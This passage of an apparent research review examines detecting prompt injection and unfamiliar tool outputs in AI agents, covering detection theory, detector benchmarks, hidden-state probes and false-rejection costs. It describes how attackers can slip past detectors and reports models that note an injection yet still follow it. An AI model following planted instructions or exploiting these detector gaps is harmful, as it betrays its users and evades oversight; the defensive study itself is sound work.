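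AUROC also averages over easy and hard cases. Suppose another detector scores 96% of malicious replies above every harmless one, but the scores of the remaining 4% have the same distribution as those of harmless replies. Its AUROC is 0.96 + 0.04/2, or 0.98, about the same as at d = 3. It can catch 95% of malicious replies without rejecting any harmless ones, but to catch 99% it has to reject 75% of harmless replies. If an attacker discovers which malicious replies belong to the 4% and sends only those, the detector will do no better than chance.

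### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

There is a limit to how far a better formula can reduce these errors. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, studied how to decide which of two known distributions an observation came from. For an agent, these could be the distribution of good replies, with density p_good, and that of bad replies, with density p_bad. The likelihood ratio of a reply x is

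Λ(x) = p_bad(x) / p_good(x).

Suppose a rule rejects every reply whose ratio is above k, and in doing so rejects a share α of the good replies. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other rule can catch more bad replies without rejecting more than α of the good ones.

If another rule also rejects a share α of good replies, the two rules differ only in the replies that one rejects and the other accepts. The replies that only the likelihood-ratio rule rejects contain the same share of all good replies as those that only the other rule rejects. But the first group all have ratios above k, while the second all have ratios of k or less. The likelihood-ratio rule therefore catches at least as many bad replies as the other rule.

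In the following invented example, the text of a reply reveals only which of four kinds it belongs to:

| Kind of reply | Share of good replies | Share of bad replies | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual format, rate only | 80% | 50% | 0.6 |
| New format, rate only | 14% | 15% | 1.1 |
| Rate with a request to the assistant | 4% | 34% | 8.5 |
| Garbled text | 2% | 1% | 0.5 |

A developer who is willing to lose 4% of good replies should reject every reply that contains a request, which catches 34% of bad replies. An OOD score fitted on good replies would first reject garbled text, the rarest kind. That would use up half of the 4%, leaving enough to reject only half of the replies that contain a request. The score would catch only 18% of bad replies overall.

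To catch 95% of bad replies, even the best rule must reject about 92% of good ones. Under any rule, the two error rates (the share of bad replies accepted and the share of good replies rejected) add up to at least 69%. This minimum equals the overlap between the two columns of shares, which is the sum of the smaller share in each row. If the columns were identical, the minimum would be 100%, as it is for Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's two worlds that look the same to the agent.

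The lemma also covers combinations of rules. Averaging energy, perplexity and distance scores computed from the same text, or taking a vote among them, still produces a rule based on that text. The combination may beat each separate score, but it cannot beat the likelihood ratio. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that randomising the decision does not help either. Conformal thresholds control the rate of false alarms by setting the point used on a score's curve, but they do not change the curve.

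That curve is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of bad inputs caught against the share of good inputs rejected. *Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves* (2019) proves that the best possible curve is concave. Each additional percentage point of good inputs rejected therefore catches no more bad inputs than the one before, and usually fewer.

Only more information can change the limit on detection. If the assistant looks up the market rate, its rule can compare the reply with that rate and easily reject "100 EUR = 151.00 USD".

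Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that the best score for OOD detection is the density of unfamiliar inputs divided by that of familiar ones. This ratio does not depend on what the model will do with an input or on how serious a mistake would be. They compared 14 ways of estimating uncertainty on data, mostly images, that several people had labelled. They ranked the methods by how well each detected unfamiliar inputs, and again by how well each identified inputs where the model did worse than the best possible predictor. The two rankings differed greatly, so a score chosen for its results on OOD benchmarks may be a poor guide to where the agent will make mistakes.

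### Learning from familiar examples alone

The likelihood ratio requires the densities of both familiar and unfamiliar data, and *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) notes that the unfamiliar density is hard to obtain. Neyman and Pearson observed earlier that the best rule against one alternative may not be the best against another. A developer who has examples only of accepted replies has to choose a rule before knowing the alternative.

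Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked when an algorithm can do this reliably. They call a familiar distribution, an unfamiliar distribution and the proportions in which they mix a domain. The algorithm has to cope with every domain in some set, but it receives only n familiar examples. From these it picks a rule h out of a fixed collection H, such as all the rules that a certain network could produce with an energy threshold. In the simplest version, where each mistake costs 1, the risk of a rule is

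R(h) = (1 − α) × R_in(h) + α × R_out(h).

Here α is now the share of unfamiliar inputs that the agent will meet, R_in is the false-alarm rate, and R_out is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the rule accepts. OOD detection is learnable under risk if some algorithm satisfies

average R(chosen rule) − lowest R in H ≤ ε(n)

for every domain in the set, where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. A learnable problem can still involve many errors. The definition requires only that the algorithm approach the best rule in H, at a rate that holds for all the domains.

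#### Why overlap prevents learning

Fang and colleagues define a domain as having overlap if both densities are positive on a set of inputs with positive measure. For short texts, a single shared text is enough. If the configured converter and a new one can both send "540 GEL = 200.00 USD", their replies overlap.

When the algorithm does not know α, learning requires what the researchers call the linear condition:

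lowest R = (1 − α) × lowest R_in + α × lowest R_out.

Roughly, the condition requires a single rule to minimise both false alarms and missed unfamiliar inputs. If H contains a rule that accepts everything, and so has no false alarms, and a rule that rejects everything, and so misses no unfamiliar inputs, the right side of the equation is zero. But with overlap, every rule makes some mistakes on the shared inputs, so the left side is above zero and the condition fails.

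For the bell curves at d = 2, the best threshold is 1 if half of the inputs are unfamiliar, and the total error is 16%. If a tenth are unfamiliar, the best threshold is 2.1 and the error is 7%. Using the threshold of 1 in the second situation would raise the error to 16%, and using 2.1 in the first would raise it to 28%. Even if both curves were known exactly, more familiar examples would not help in choosing the threshold, because they contain no information about α.

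A developer who can estimate how often unfamiliar replies arrive can therefore still choose a sensible threshold, despite the impossibility result. A small overlap also matters little in practice, since a text that accounts for one reply in a million would break the linear condition but add very little error.

AUROC does not depend on α, but Fang and colleagues prove that overlap can prevent learning under this measure as well, because different unfamiliar distributions call for different rankings. In the example from Li and colleagues, with the familiar bell curve centred on 0 and the unfamiliar one on 2, ranking inputs by their value gives the best possible AUROC, 0.92. If the unfamiliar curve is centred on −2 instead, the same ranking gives 0.08. Ranking by distance from 0 gives 0.86 in both cases. The familiar examples are the same in both cases, so the algorithm cannot use them to select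 the ranking that would reach 0.92.

Fang and colleagues prove that when there is only one familiar class, overlap makes detection unlearnable under risk for the energy score, softmax confidence and fully connected networks. They suspect that there are exceptions with several classes.

#### Assumptions that allow learning

Removing the overlap is not enough to make detection learnable. The researchers prove that learning under risk still fails for the large group of rule collections that have finite VC dimension, can reject any given input, and include rules that accept unlimited numbers of inputs. VC dimension is the largest number of inputs the rules can divide in every possible way, and in ordinary classification a finite value normally guarantees learning. In OOD detection, however, unfamiliar inputs can fall in the gaps between familiar examples, where the algorithm has no evidence about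 them.

Learning becomes possible under stronger assumptions:

- If familiar and unfamiliar inputs never coincide and the number of possible inputs is finite, a large enough network can learn to detect the unfamiliar ones, including with an energy score.
- If only a finite number of familiar distributions are possible, learning under risk succeeds exactly when each of them has a rule that is nearly best on both kinds of error, against all its possible unfamiliar distributions at once.
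- If the combined density of familiar and unfamiliar inputs stays between fixed limits, and H contains a perfect rule for each domain without being too flexible, learning succeeds too.

Tool outputs of limited length technically meet the requirement that the number of inputs be finite, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different replies of ten tokens. The theorem for one familiar class also requires H to contain almost every possible way of dividing the inputs. An algorithm with so few constraints has little basis for judging replies it has not seen, so the guarantee would be of little use with any realistic number of examples.

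The limits on density rule out unfamiliar inputs that concentrate in a tiny region. That assumption may be reasonable for naturally occurring data, but an attacker can send the same malicious text every time.

### What non-uniform learning recovers

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxed the definition of learnability. Under uniform learnability, a developer can say in advance how many familiar examples will be enough for a given accuracy and confidence, whatever the domain. Under non-uniform learnability, the number may depend on the domain. The algorithm keeps drawing examples and eventually stops with a rule that has the required accuracy, but nobody can say beforehand how many examples it will need.

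| Assumption about the inputs | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar regions do not meet | no | no |
| Every unfamiliar input is more than τ from every familiar one | yes | if the familiar region has limited size |
| Regions do not meet, and one of the two densities changes smoothly | yes | if the familiar region has limited size |
| Regions do not meet, and the familiar one is convex | no | no |
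| As above, and the familiar distribution has a density | yes | no |

A convex region contains every point on the line between any two of its points. The last two rows apply to inputs with two or more dimensions. Each "yes" means an algorithm exists for all domains that satisfy the assumption, provided the algorithm knows constants such as τ in advance.

The algorithm for the second row draws a ball of radius τ around each familiar example and accepts a new input only if it falls inside at least one ball. This is a nearest-neighbour score with k = 1 and threshold τ. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, because those are all more than τ away from every familiar example. It may reject many familiar inputs at first, but the balls cover more of them as examples accumulate. The algorithm can measure its remaining false alarms on further familiar inputs, so it can determine when to stop adding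 examples without using any unfamiliar inputs.

This result gives some theoretical support to distance scores, but the gap τ is a strong assumption for tool outputs. A new converter can use the same format as the configured one, and an attacker can copy that format. If the embeddings of unfamiliar replies come closer than τ to accepted ones, the guarantee no longer holds and the algorithm can accept them.

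The result in the first row of the table disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever H contains a perfect rule for each domain and is simple enough for ordinary classification. In Garov and Chaudhuri's counterexample, each rule accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one, and the unfamiliar input is the excluded number, which a learner cannot identify from familiar examples. For domains with separate regions in general, they show that no algorithm can guarantee an average error below α(1 − α). If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, this bound is 9%, while accepting everything gives an error of 10%.

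None of the positive results in the table allows overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri note that detection can be learnable for some overlapping distributions if the algorithm knows α. This fits the bell-curve example, where knowing α is enough to choose the threshold. The algorithm then approaches the lowest achievable error, which is still above zero. Garov and Chaudhuri also suggest judging inputs in batches, since an unlabelled batch could help an algorithm estimate α.

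*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026), which discusses ordinary classification, questions the value of non-uniform learnability because it provides no advance bound on the number of examples needed, though it adds that such a bound is only one possible use of the theory. The objection matters less if the algorithm can detect when it has seen enough examples, as it can under Garov and Chaudhuri's definition. But a developer setting up a new tool still could not know in advance how many replies that would take.

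### The Defense Trilemma

A defence can rewrite a suspicious reply instead of rejecting it. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi et al., 2026) proves a limit on defences that rewrite inputs before a language model reads them. In the proof, X is the space of possible inputs, and f(x) scores how far the model's response to an input x would depart from safe behaviour. An input is safe if f(x) is below a threshold τ (here a level of harm, not a distance) and unsafe if f(x) is above it. The defence is a function D from inputs to inputs.

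The theorem assumes that X is connected, meaning that it does not split into separate pieces, and that it is a Hausdorff space, in which any two different points have neighbourhoods that do not meet. It also assumes that f is continuous and that both safe and unsafe inputs exist. No defence can then have all three of these properties:

- Continuity: small changes in the input cause only small changes in the rewritten version.
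- Utility preservation: D(x) = x for every safe input.
- Completeness: f(D(x)) < τ for every input.

The simplest case is an input x between 0 and 1, with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. The defence must leave safe inputs such as 0.4, 0.49 and 0.499 unchanged. By continuity, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, although 0.5 is not below the threshold. The general proof works the same way. In a connected space, the safe region has boundary points that do not belong to it, and a continuous defence that leaves all safe inputs unchanged must also leave those points unchanged. The researchers verified the theory in the proof checker Lean.

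The theorem guarantees only that some input exactly at the threshold gets through unchanged. This failure is harmless if the model's behaviour at that level is harmless. A stronger theorem shows that clearly unsafe inputs also get through if the score rises steeply enough near the boundary compared with how fast the defence can lower it.

The trilemma does not apply to a filter that may reject inputs. The paper's introduction includes classifiers that flag suspicious prompts among the defences with this structure, but its exceptions cover discrete classifiers, hard blocklists and systems that may reject inputs. One of its counterexamples is in effect a rejection filter. It takes inputs between 0 and 1, leaves those below 0.5 unchanged and replaces the rest with 0. If 0 represents the message "no result available", the filter passes every safe input and blocks every unsafe one. The theorem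 does not cover this filter because its output jumps at the threshold.

The paper's experiment illustrates the value of jumps. Bhatt and colleagues measured GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses to prompts arranged on a grid by how indirect each prompt was and how much authority it invoked. Of the 82 cells they filled, 66 were unsafe. They then simulated defences that could move a prompt a limited number of steps across the grid. This left 55 cells unsafe with one step, 3 with five steps, and none with eight.

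An OOD filter can escape the trilemma and still be inaccurate. The filter in the counterexample works because it uses f, the actual harm each input would cause. An OOD filter has only a measure of unfamiliarity, and the Neyman–Pearson limit still applies to it.

Bhatt and colleagues also prove a version for finite sets, which suits text better because it does not assume continuity. A defence that leaves safe inputs unchanged and makes every unsafe one safe must turn at least two different inputs into the same output. A rejection filter does this whenever it replaces a reply with a standard message. The language model then cannot recover the original reply, so a developer who wants to investigate attacks or restore wrongly rejected replies has to store the originals first.

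## Prompt-injection detectors tested on new sources

A prompt-injection detector is a classifier trained to separate texts with planted instructions from harmless ones. It therefore needs examples of both, whereas an OOD filter needs only examples of replies that the agent has accepted. The travel assistant's developer might label several thousand past replies and train the classifier to output the probability that a new reply contains an attack.

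Training on both groups lets the detector approximate the likelihood ratio, which an OOD score cannot do. In the earlier example with four kinds of reply, the detector could learn to reject replies that contain a request before it rejects garbled ones.

However, the approximation is reliable only for texts like those in the training data, and a reply from the second converter is out of distribution for the detector too. An OOD filter would give such a reply a high score, but a trained detector still outputs a probability, which may be close to 0 or 1 for reasons unrelated to attacks. If every attack in the training data arrived by e-mail and every harmless text came from the converter, the detector might simply learn to flag e-mails. It would then flag the guesthouse's genuine confirmation and miss an instruction planted in a converter's reply.

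### Leaving out whole datasets

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured this problem with a test that imitates the arrival of a new source. The data came from 18 public datasets with about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious texts included harmful requests and jailbreaks as well as injections in e-mails and tool outputs. The detectors were linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's hidden state h and compute

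p(attack) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

where training sets the weights w and the constant b.

In ordinary cross-validation, every dataset contributes texts to both training and testing. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, Fomin trained the probe on all datasets except one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. Two closely related datasets counted as one, so there were 17 rounds.

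| Model the probe reads | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The averages hide large differences between datasets and between models. When the training data included business e-mails from the Enron collection, the Llama probe correctly passed 99.2% of the Enron e-mails in the test. Without them, it passed 82.6%, wrongly flagging about one in six. When InjecAgent, a set of attacks planted in tool outputs, was left out of training, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of its attacks and the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

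This is probably partly because the probes learn to identify datasets. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless texts, so any feature that identifies one of these also reveals the label. Such features are easy to find, since a second probe, trained to identify which dataset a text came from, was right 89.1% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 96.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts the hidden state into a much larger set of numbers, most of them zero.

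The shortcuts may not cause the whole drop, and Fomin does not claim that they do. Removing 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets barely changed the AUROC, because other features made up for them. Removing the 16 directions in the hidden state that best identified datasets raised accuracy by 21 points on one collection of e-mail attacks but lowered it by 34 points on InjecAgent. The signals that identify attacks therefore seem to overlap with those that identify datasets. None of seven standard remedies raised overall accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

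A simpler score based on Mahalanobis distance, which needs no training, had the same problem. It was 5.8 points less accurate than the trained probe on left-out datasets, and the gap was largest on indirect injection.

### Detection with few false positives

Agents read far more harmless text than attacks, so a detector is useful only if it rarely flags harmless text. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, measured the share of attacks that detectors caught when the threshold let them flag 1%, 5% or 10% of harmless prompts. They trained on 694 prompts and then tested on unseen prompts from the same datasets and on three new collections:

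- harmful requests mixed with ordinary instructions;
- injections mixed with NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks;
- Qualifire, a larger benchmark of injections and harmless prompts in equal numbers.

At a 5% false-positive rate, a fine-tuned DeBERTa text encoder caught 94% of the attacks from familiar datasets but only 52% of those in the first new collection. It averaged 60% on the second, though the result varied widely with the training sample. One of the stronger detectors caught 31% of the attacks in Qualifire.

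The best type of detector also changed from one collection to the next. On the collection with NotInject, a simple word-frequency model had the best balance between missed attacks and false positives. Adding hand-written flags for typical attack phrases reduced the share of attacks it caught at a 1% false-positive rate from 23% to 1%, although such flags had improved the same model on familiar data. LLM Guard, an existing security tool, caught no attacks on this collection at a 1% false-positive rate, but it was the strongest of the compared detectors on Qualifire at both the 1% and 5% rates.

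These tests used prompts, not tool outputs. They also set each low-false-positive threshold using the test's own harmless prompts, which a developer cannot do for a source that has not yet appeared. *Confidently Wrong* instead set three detectors' thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts in one dataset, then applied those thresholds unchanged to other kinds of data. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%. The detectors gave the missed attacks an average attack probability of 1% or less, so asking the user about replies with middling scores would not have caught most of them.

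### Open detectors on agents' inputs

Mozilla.ai compared ten freely available detectors in *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*. The attacks came from BIPIA, a benchmark of e-mails, tables and other documents with planted instructions. PIGuard had an F1 score of 0.86 on e-mails and 0.91 on tables. Sentinel scored 0.87 on e-mails but 0.03 on tables. Mozilla.ai concluded that PIGuard was effective against indirect injection.

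The test only weakly supports that conclusion. The harmless examples were prompts from a different collection, so a detector could have done well by flagging anything that looked like an e-mail or a table. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) raises the same objection to web benchmarks that lack matched pages with and without an attack. The published precision and recall also imply that PIGuard flagged about a quarter of the harmless prompts.

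*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) provides a better test for agents, evaluating 15 detectors on tool outputs from two agent benchmarks. AgentDojo covers office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and τ-bench covers customer service for a shop and an airline. Both benchmarks supply the correct tool calls for each task. Liu replayed these calls without a language model, once in a clean environment and once with planted instructions, and labelled an output as injected if it differed from its clean version. The harmless and injected outputs therefore came from the same tools in the same formats.

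| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged, default threshold | BIPIA attacks caught | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

The last three columns use a threshold that flags 1% of the harmless texts in the same test. PIGuard was the best detector on BIPIA and one of the worst on AgentDojo. By default, it gave the highest possible attack score to a harmless message confirming a password update.

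PIGuard's training data explains much of this. Liu found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs in it, which further weakens Mozilla.ai's conclusion. The data also contained 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but only as short prompts. When Liu planted InjecAgent's attacks in τ-bench outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those it had trained on and 55.8% of the others, so training on an attack's words did not help it detect them in a new kind of text.

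Horizon-Labs shows that a trained detector can still work well on unfamiliar tools. Its developers trained it on agent-style inputs, and Liu found no overlap between its training data and the benchmarks. The travel assistant's developer would do better to choose a detector trained on tool outputs than one that scores well on prompts. Attackers who adapt to a detector lower its performance, so all these detection rates are upper bounds.

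The detectors' false-positive rankings were more consistent across the two agent benchmarks than their detection rankings. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.67 for false positives and 0.28 for detection. A developer can therefore learn something about a detector's false positives on new tools by testing it on existing ones, but much less about which attacks it will miss.

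Using a general language model as a judge has similar problems. Liu gave two such judges the user's request along with the tool output. They caught between 54% and 78% of attacks on the agent benchmarks, but at most 15% on BIPIA. Fomin found that a judge's detection rate for indirect injections could range from 11% to 93% depending on the wording of its instructions. With the wording that reached 93%, the judge also flagged 91% of harmless BIPIA e-mails.

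New sources can also contain legitimate instructions. A guesthouse may explain how to collect a key, and a converter may require a currency code in a different format. In *AgentDyn*, a benchmark that Gupta and Tembey cite, defences block helpful instructions of this kind. In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026), harmless technical instructions made up 30% of a sample of false positives, and discussions of security or software platforms made up another 26%. VISTA-Guard's much higher rejection rate for normal calls to unseen tools may have a similar cause.

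### Probes for exposure to an injection

Detectors that read only text cannot use the internal state of the agent's model as it reads a planted instruction. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the hidden state just before the model begins to write. The probes detect exposed turns, meaning those in which the latest tool output contains an injected attack, whether or not the model then obeys it. They learn from both exposed and unexposed turns, whereas the layerwise method of Min and colleagues needs only clean examples.

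The researchers recorded eight open models, with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, working through AgentDojo tasks. They combined four groups of tasks, four versions of the agent's instructions and six attack templates into 92 usable settings. They trained each probe on eight settings from office and messaging tasks. The hardest test used 16 settings from banking and travel tasks, in which the attack templates and the agent's instructions were also new. The best probe for each model had an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979.

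The researchers also compared training labels on one of the models, Qwen3-8B. Probes trained to detect exposure reached AUROCs of 0.959 to 0.976 on four held-out sets, compared with 0.825 to 0.891 for probes trained to predict whether the attack would eventually succeed.

These probes lost much less performance on new tasks than Fomin's did on new datasets. One reason may be that they had to learn only one kind of attack. Another is the amount of training data, since the gap between training and test performance shrank as the researchers added examples. The Qwen3-8B probe also reached 0.965 on a mixture of two other agent benchmarks, which is good evidence that it had learned more than AgentDojo's formats.

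The figures are still somewhat favourable. The researchers chose the best layer for each model using its results on the hardest test, although a developer could choose it on a separate set of examples. The unexposed turns also include those before the agent has called any tool, which are probably easy to tell from turns that follow an injected output.

#### Recognising a risk without acting on it

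A model can follow an injection even when a probe detects that the model has read it. Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had just read an injection and the probe had flagged it. They used GPT-5.4 to classify the model's written reasoning and next action.

| Reasoning and action | Turns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the risk, but the action is not an effective defence | 298 | 47.0% |
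| Reasoning does not mention the risk | 196 | 30.9% |
| Reasoning rejects the injection and the action is safe | 140 | 22.1% |

The 47.0% includes actions that carried out or prepared the attack, but it is not an attack success rate, because GPT-5.4 was given only one turn at a time. The turns also come from Qwen3-8B, a small 2025 model, in two of the hardest settings. Across the whole experiment, attacks succeeded in 24.1% of Qwen3-8B's runs that contained an injection, compared with 1.5% for Kimi-K3 and 0.4% for GLM-5.2, both released in mid-2026. The Kimi-K3 figure covers fewer settings. The gap between recognising an attack and resisting it may therefore be much smaller in stronger models.

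The researchers also used the probe to decide when to add an instruction to the model's reasoning instead of rejecting the tool output. When the exposure score passed 0.5, they inserted a short passage at the start of the reasoning with instructions to take only facts from the tool output and ignore any side tasks. In difficult settings, this cut the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B. On tasks without attacks, Qwen3.5-27B's success rate fell from 92.4% to 89.7%, compared with a fall to 82.4% when the researchers inserted the passage at every turn.

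This kind of response would let the travel assistant keep a correct exchange rate that arrived with a planted instruction. But the assistant might also use a false rate from the same hostile source, because the inserted passage is an instruction to extract facts and does not help the model check them.

### Five internal signals compared

Gupta and Tembey compared five methods on a Qwen model and a Gemma model: the exposure probe, Attention Tracker, PIShield, J-Lens, and Role Confusion. PIShield is a linear classifier trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones. J-Lens translates hidden states into words the model could be about to use, and a probe then looks for concepts related to attacks. Role Confusion measures how closely the model's representation of outside text resembles its representation of a trusted system message.

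The researchers gave every attack and harmless control the same format, a trusted task followed by labelled outside content. They counted an attack as successful only if the response materially followed the planted instruction. By this standard, 800 of the 2,000 attacks succeeded on Qwen and 569 of 2,000 on Gemma. These numbers do not measure how often attacks normally succeed, because the researchers had replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions.

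| Method | Qwen, all attacks | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, all attacks | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure probe | 0.836 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.683 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| J-Lens | 0.811 | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.711 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.707 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| PIShield | 0.793 | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.935 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
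| Role Confusion | 0.707 | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.757 |

All figures are AUROCs against the same harmless controls. On both models, J-Lens, like PIShield, detected failed attacks better than successful ones, while the exposure probe and Role Confusion, like Attention Tracker, detected successful ones better. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection is easy for a model to represent as suspicious and to refuse. A subtler one may leave a weaker sign but influence the response more.

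The figure for all attacks is an average of the other two, weighted by the number of attacks in each group, so it depends on how many attacks succeed. On Qwen, where 40% succeeded, PIShield and Attention Tracker appear equally good. If 70% had succeeded and the separate figures had stayed the same, PIShield would have scored 0.72 and Attention Tracker 0.87.

*BASIS*, a separate study that Gupta and Tembey discuss, supports the distinction between detecting an injection and predicting whether it will succeed. Its detector perfectly separated prompts with and without injections, but the same score predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.707. A probe trained on successful attacks reached 0.953.

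A sign that an attack is influencing the response is a good reason for the agent to stop its next action, but a sign that an injection is present is better evidence about the source. A converter that plants an instruction is hostile even if the model ignores it this time.

The exposure probe did worse here than in the tests by Dong and colleagues, where its lowest AUROC on the hardest test was 0.934. The change of format may partly explain this, but the models and attacks also differed, and Gupta and Tembey had adapted several of the methods. Their comparison covers only two fairly small models and one format. Differences in attack length, wording or type could also explain some of the split between successful and failed attacks. J-Lens also cannot block an attack before the model starts writing, because it reads part of the response.

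### False data without instructions

Tests of injection detectors label a text as an attack if it contains an instruction that the attacker wants the model to follow. They would therefore label "540 GEL = 150.00 USD" as harmless, even though the correct amount is 200 dollars. As a result, even a perfect AUROC on these tests doesn't measure how often a detector accepts false data.

There are also reasons to expect these detectors to miss it. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026), which studies AI-assisted investigations, points out that current defences look for instructions and largely miss false claims. One detector, DataSentinel, gives a model a known instruction and the suspicious text, and raises an alarm if the text stops the model from following the instruction. The model would still follow the instruction if the text contained a false exchange rate, so DataSentinel would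 raise no alarm. In *WAInjectBench*, another benchmark that Gupta and Tembey cite, detectors did substantially worse on web attacks that lacked explicit instructions or visible alterations.

The exposure probes probably have the same limitation. Dong and colleagues compared the probes' scores with how strongly each model endorsed various statements about its situation. For Qwen3-8B, the scores most closely matched its endorsement of the statement that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond, and a bare exchange rate contains no such directive.

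A model's hidden state might still contain some sign that a value is wrong, especially if the model has learned roughly what the lari is worth. Testing this would require probes trained on matched pairs of true and false replies that contain no instructions. Neither the exposure study nor the comparison of five signals included such pairs.

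## The cost of false rejection and the choice of threshold

The developer must choose a threshold for both an injection detector and an OOD filter. The best threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is and how often harmful replies arrive.

### What a wrong refusal costs

The most direct effect of a false rejection is a failed task. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measures this effect in agents that act in a physical setting. One agent completed 61.9% of a set of safe tasks without a guardrail, but only 45.2% when a guardrail called EMBGuard checked its plans. EMBGuard's false-positive rate was 26.8%. Also giving EMBGuard an image of what the agent could see lowered that rate to 18.1% and raised completion to 50.7%, but made it easier for attacks to get through.

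A refusal can also block a correction or a warning, such as a genuine cancellation notice from the guesthouse. A missing exchange rate at least stops the task visibly, but without the cancellation notice the assistant can carry on planning around a room that the user no longer has.

Checks take time even when they find nothing. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) timed three guard models that inspect every tool call before it runs. Their own model took 0.6 seconds per check and about 2.5 seconds per task, or 7% of the total time. The other two took about 0.9 seconds per check. A false rejection adds more delay because the agent then has to look for another source.

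If an agent asks the user instead of refusing, each false positive becomes a question, and users who see too many questions stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. In a controlled study, a research vendor replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with a classifier. But the decline within sessions is consistent with people getting used to approving.

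### What agents gain from unfamiliar tools

An agent that refuses everything unfamiliar also fails at tasks that require a new tool. *ToolCompass* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on a simulated collection of apps, then tested them on 417 tasks that each required at least one tool from apps absent in training. The agents had to learn how such a tool worked by calling it, reading the result or error message, and trying again.

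The table gives success rates for several training methods on Qwen3.5-9B, the larger of the two models tested. GRPO rewards an agent according to whether the whole task succeeds. MatchTIR also rewards calls that match a reference solution, which discourages the agent from experimenting. ToolCompass adds a step to GRPO that groups tools by what they do, so that experience with one app's search function carries over to another's.

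| Training method | Tasks with familiar tools | Tasks with unseen tools |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 70.8% | 61.2% |
| MatchTIR | 75.6% | 58.3% |
| ToolCompass | 78.2% | 70.0% |

Discouraging trial calls improved results with familiar tools but worsened them with unseen ones. On the unseen-tool tasks, agents trained with MatchTIR made an average of 4.21 useful trial calls, compared with 10.47 for GRPO and 12.61 for ToolCompass. ToolCompass also reduced unproductive trial calls to 4.07, from 12.75 with GRPO, so choosing trial calls better was more effective than making fewer of them.

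An OOD filter would restrict an agent's experiments more than MatchTIR does, because it could withhold the results and error messages the agent learns from. However, the tests included no hostile tools, so they measure the benefit of trying new tools but not the risk.

### Small error rates over many calls

Suppose a filter wrongly rejects 1% of harmless replies, and a task needs 50 such replies. If the errors are independent, all 50 replies pass with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, so the filter interrupts 39% of tasks. To interrupt no more than 5% of tasks, it could wrongly reject only about one harmless reply in 1,000. At the 5% rejection rate for safe prompts that Ganguly and colleagues fixed in their OR-Bench test, the filter would interrupt 92% of these tasks.

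In practice, wrong rejections tend to cluster. If the second converter's format triggers the filter once, it will probably trigger it on every call. The average remains 0.5 wrong rejections per task, but they are concentrated in fewer tasks, and retrying the same tool in those tasks doesn't help.

When attacks are rare, even an accurate filter can reject more harmless replies than malicious ones. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is malicious, and the filter catches 95% of malicious replies while rejecting 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 replies, it rejects 95 of the 100 malicious ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of its 1,094 rejections, or about 9%, are correct.

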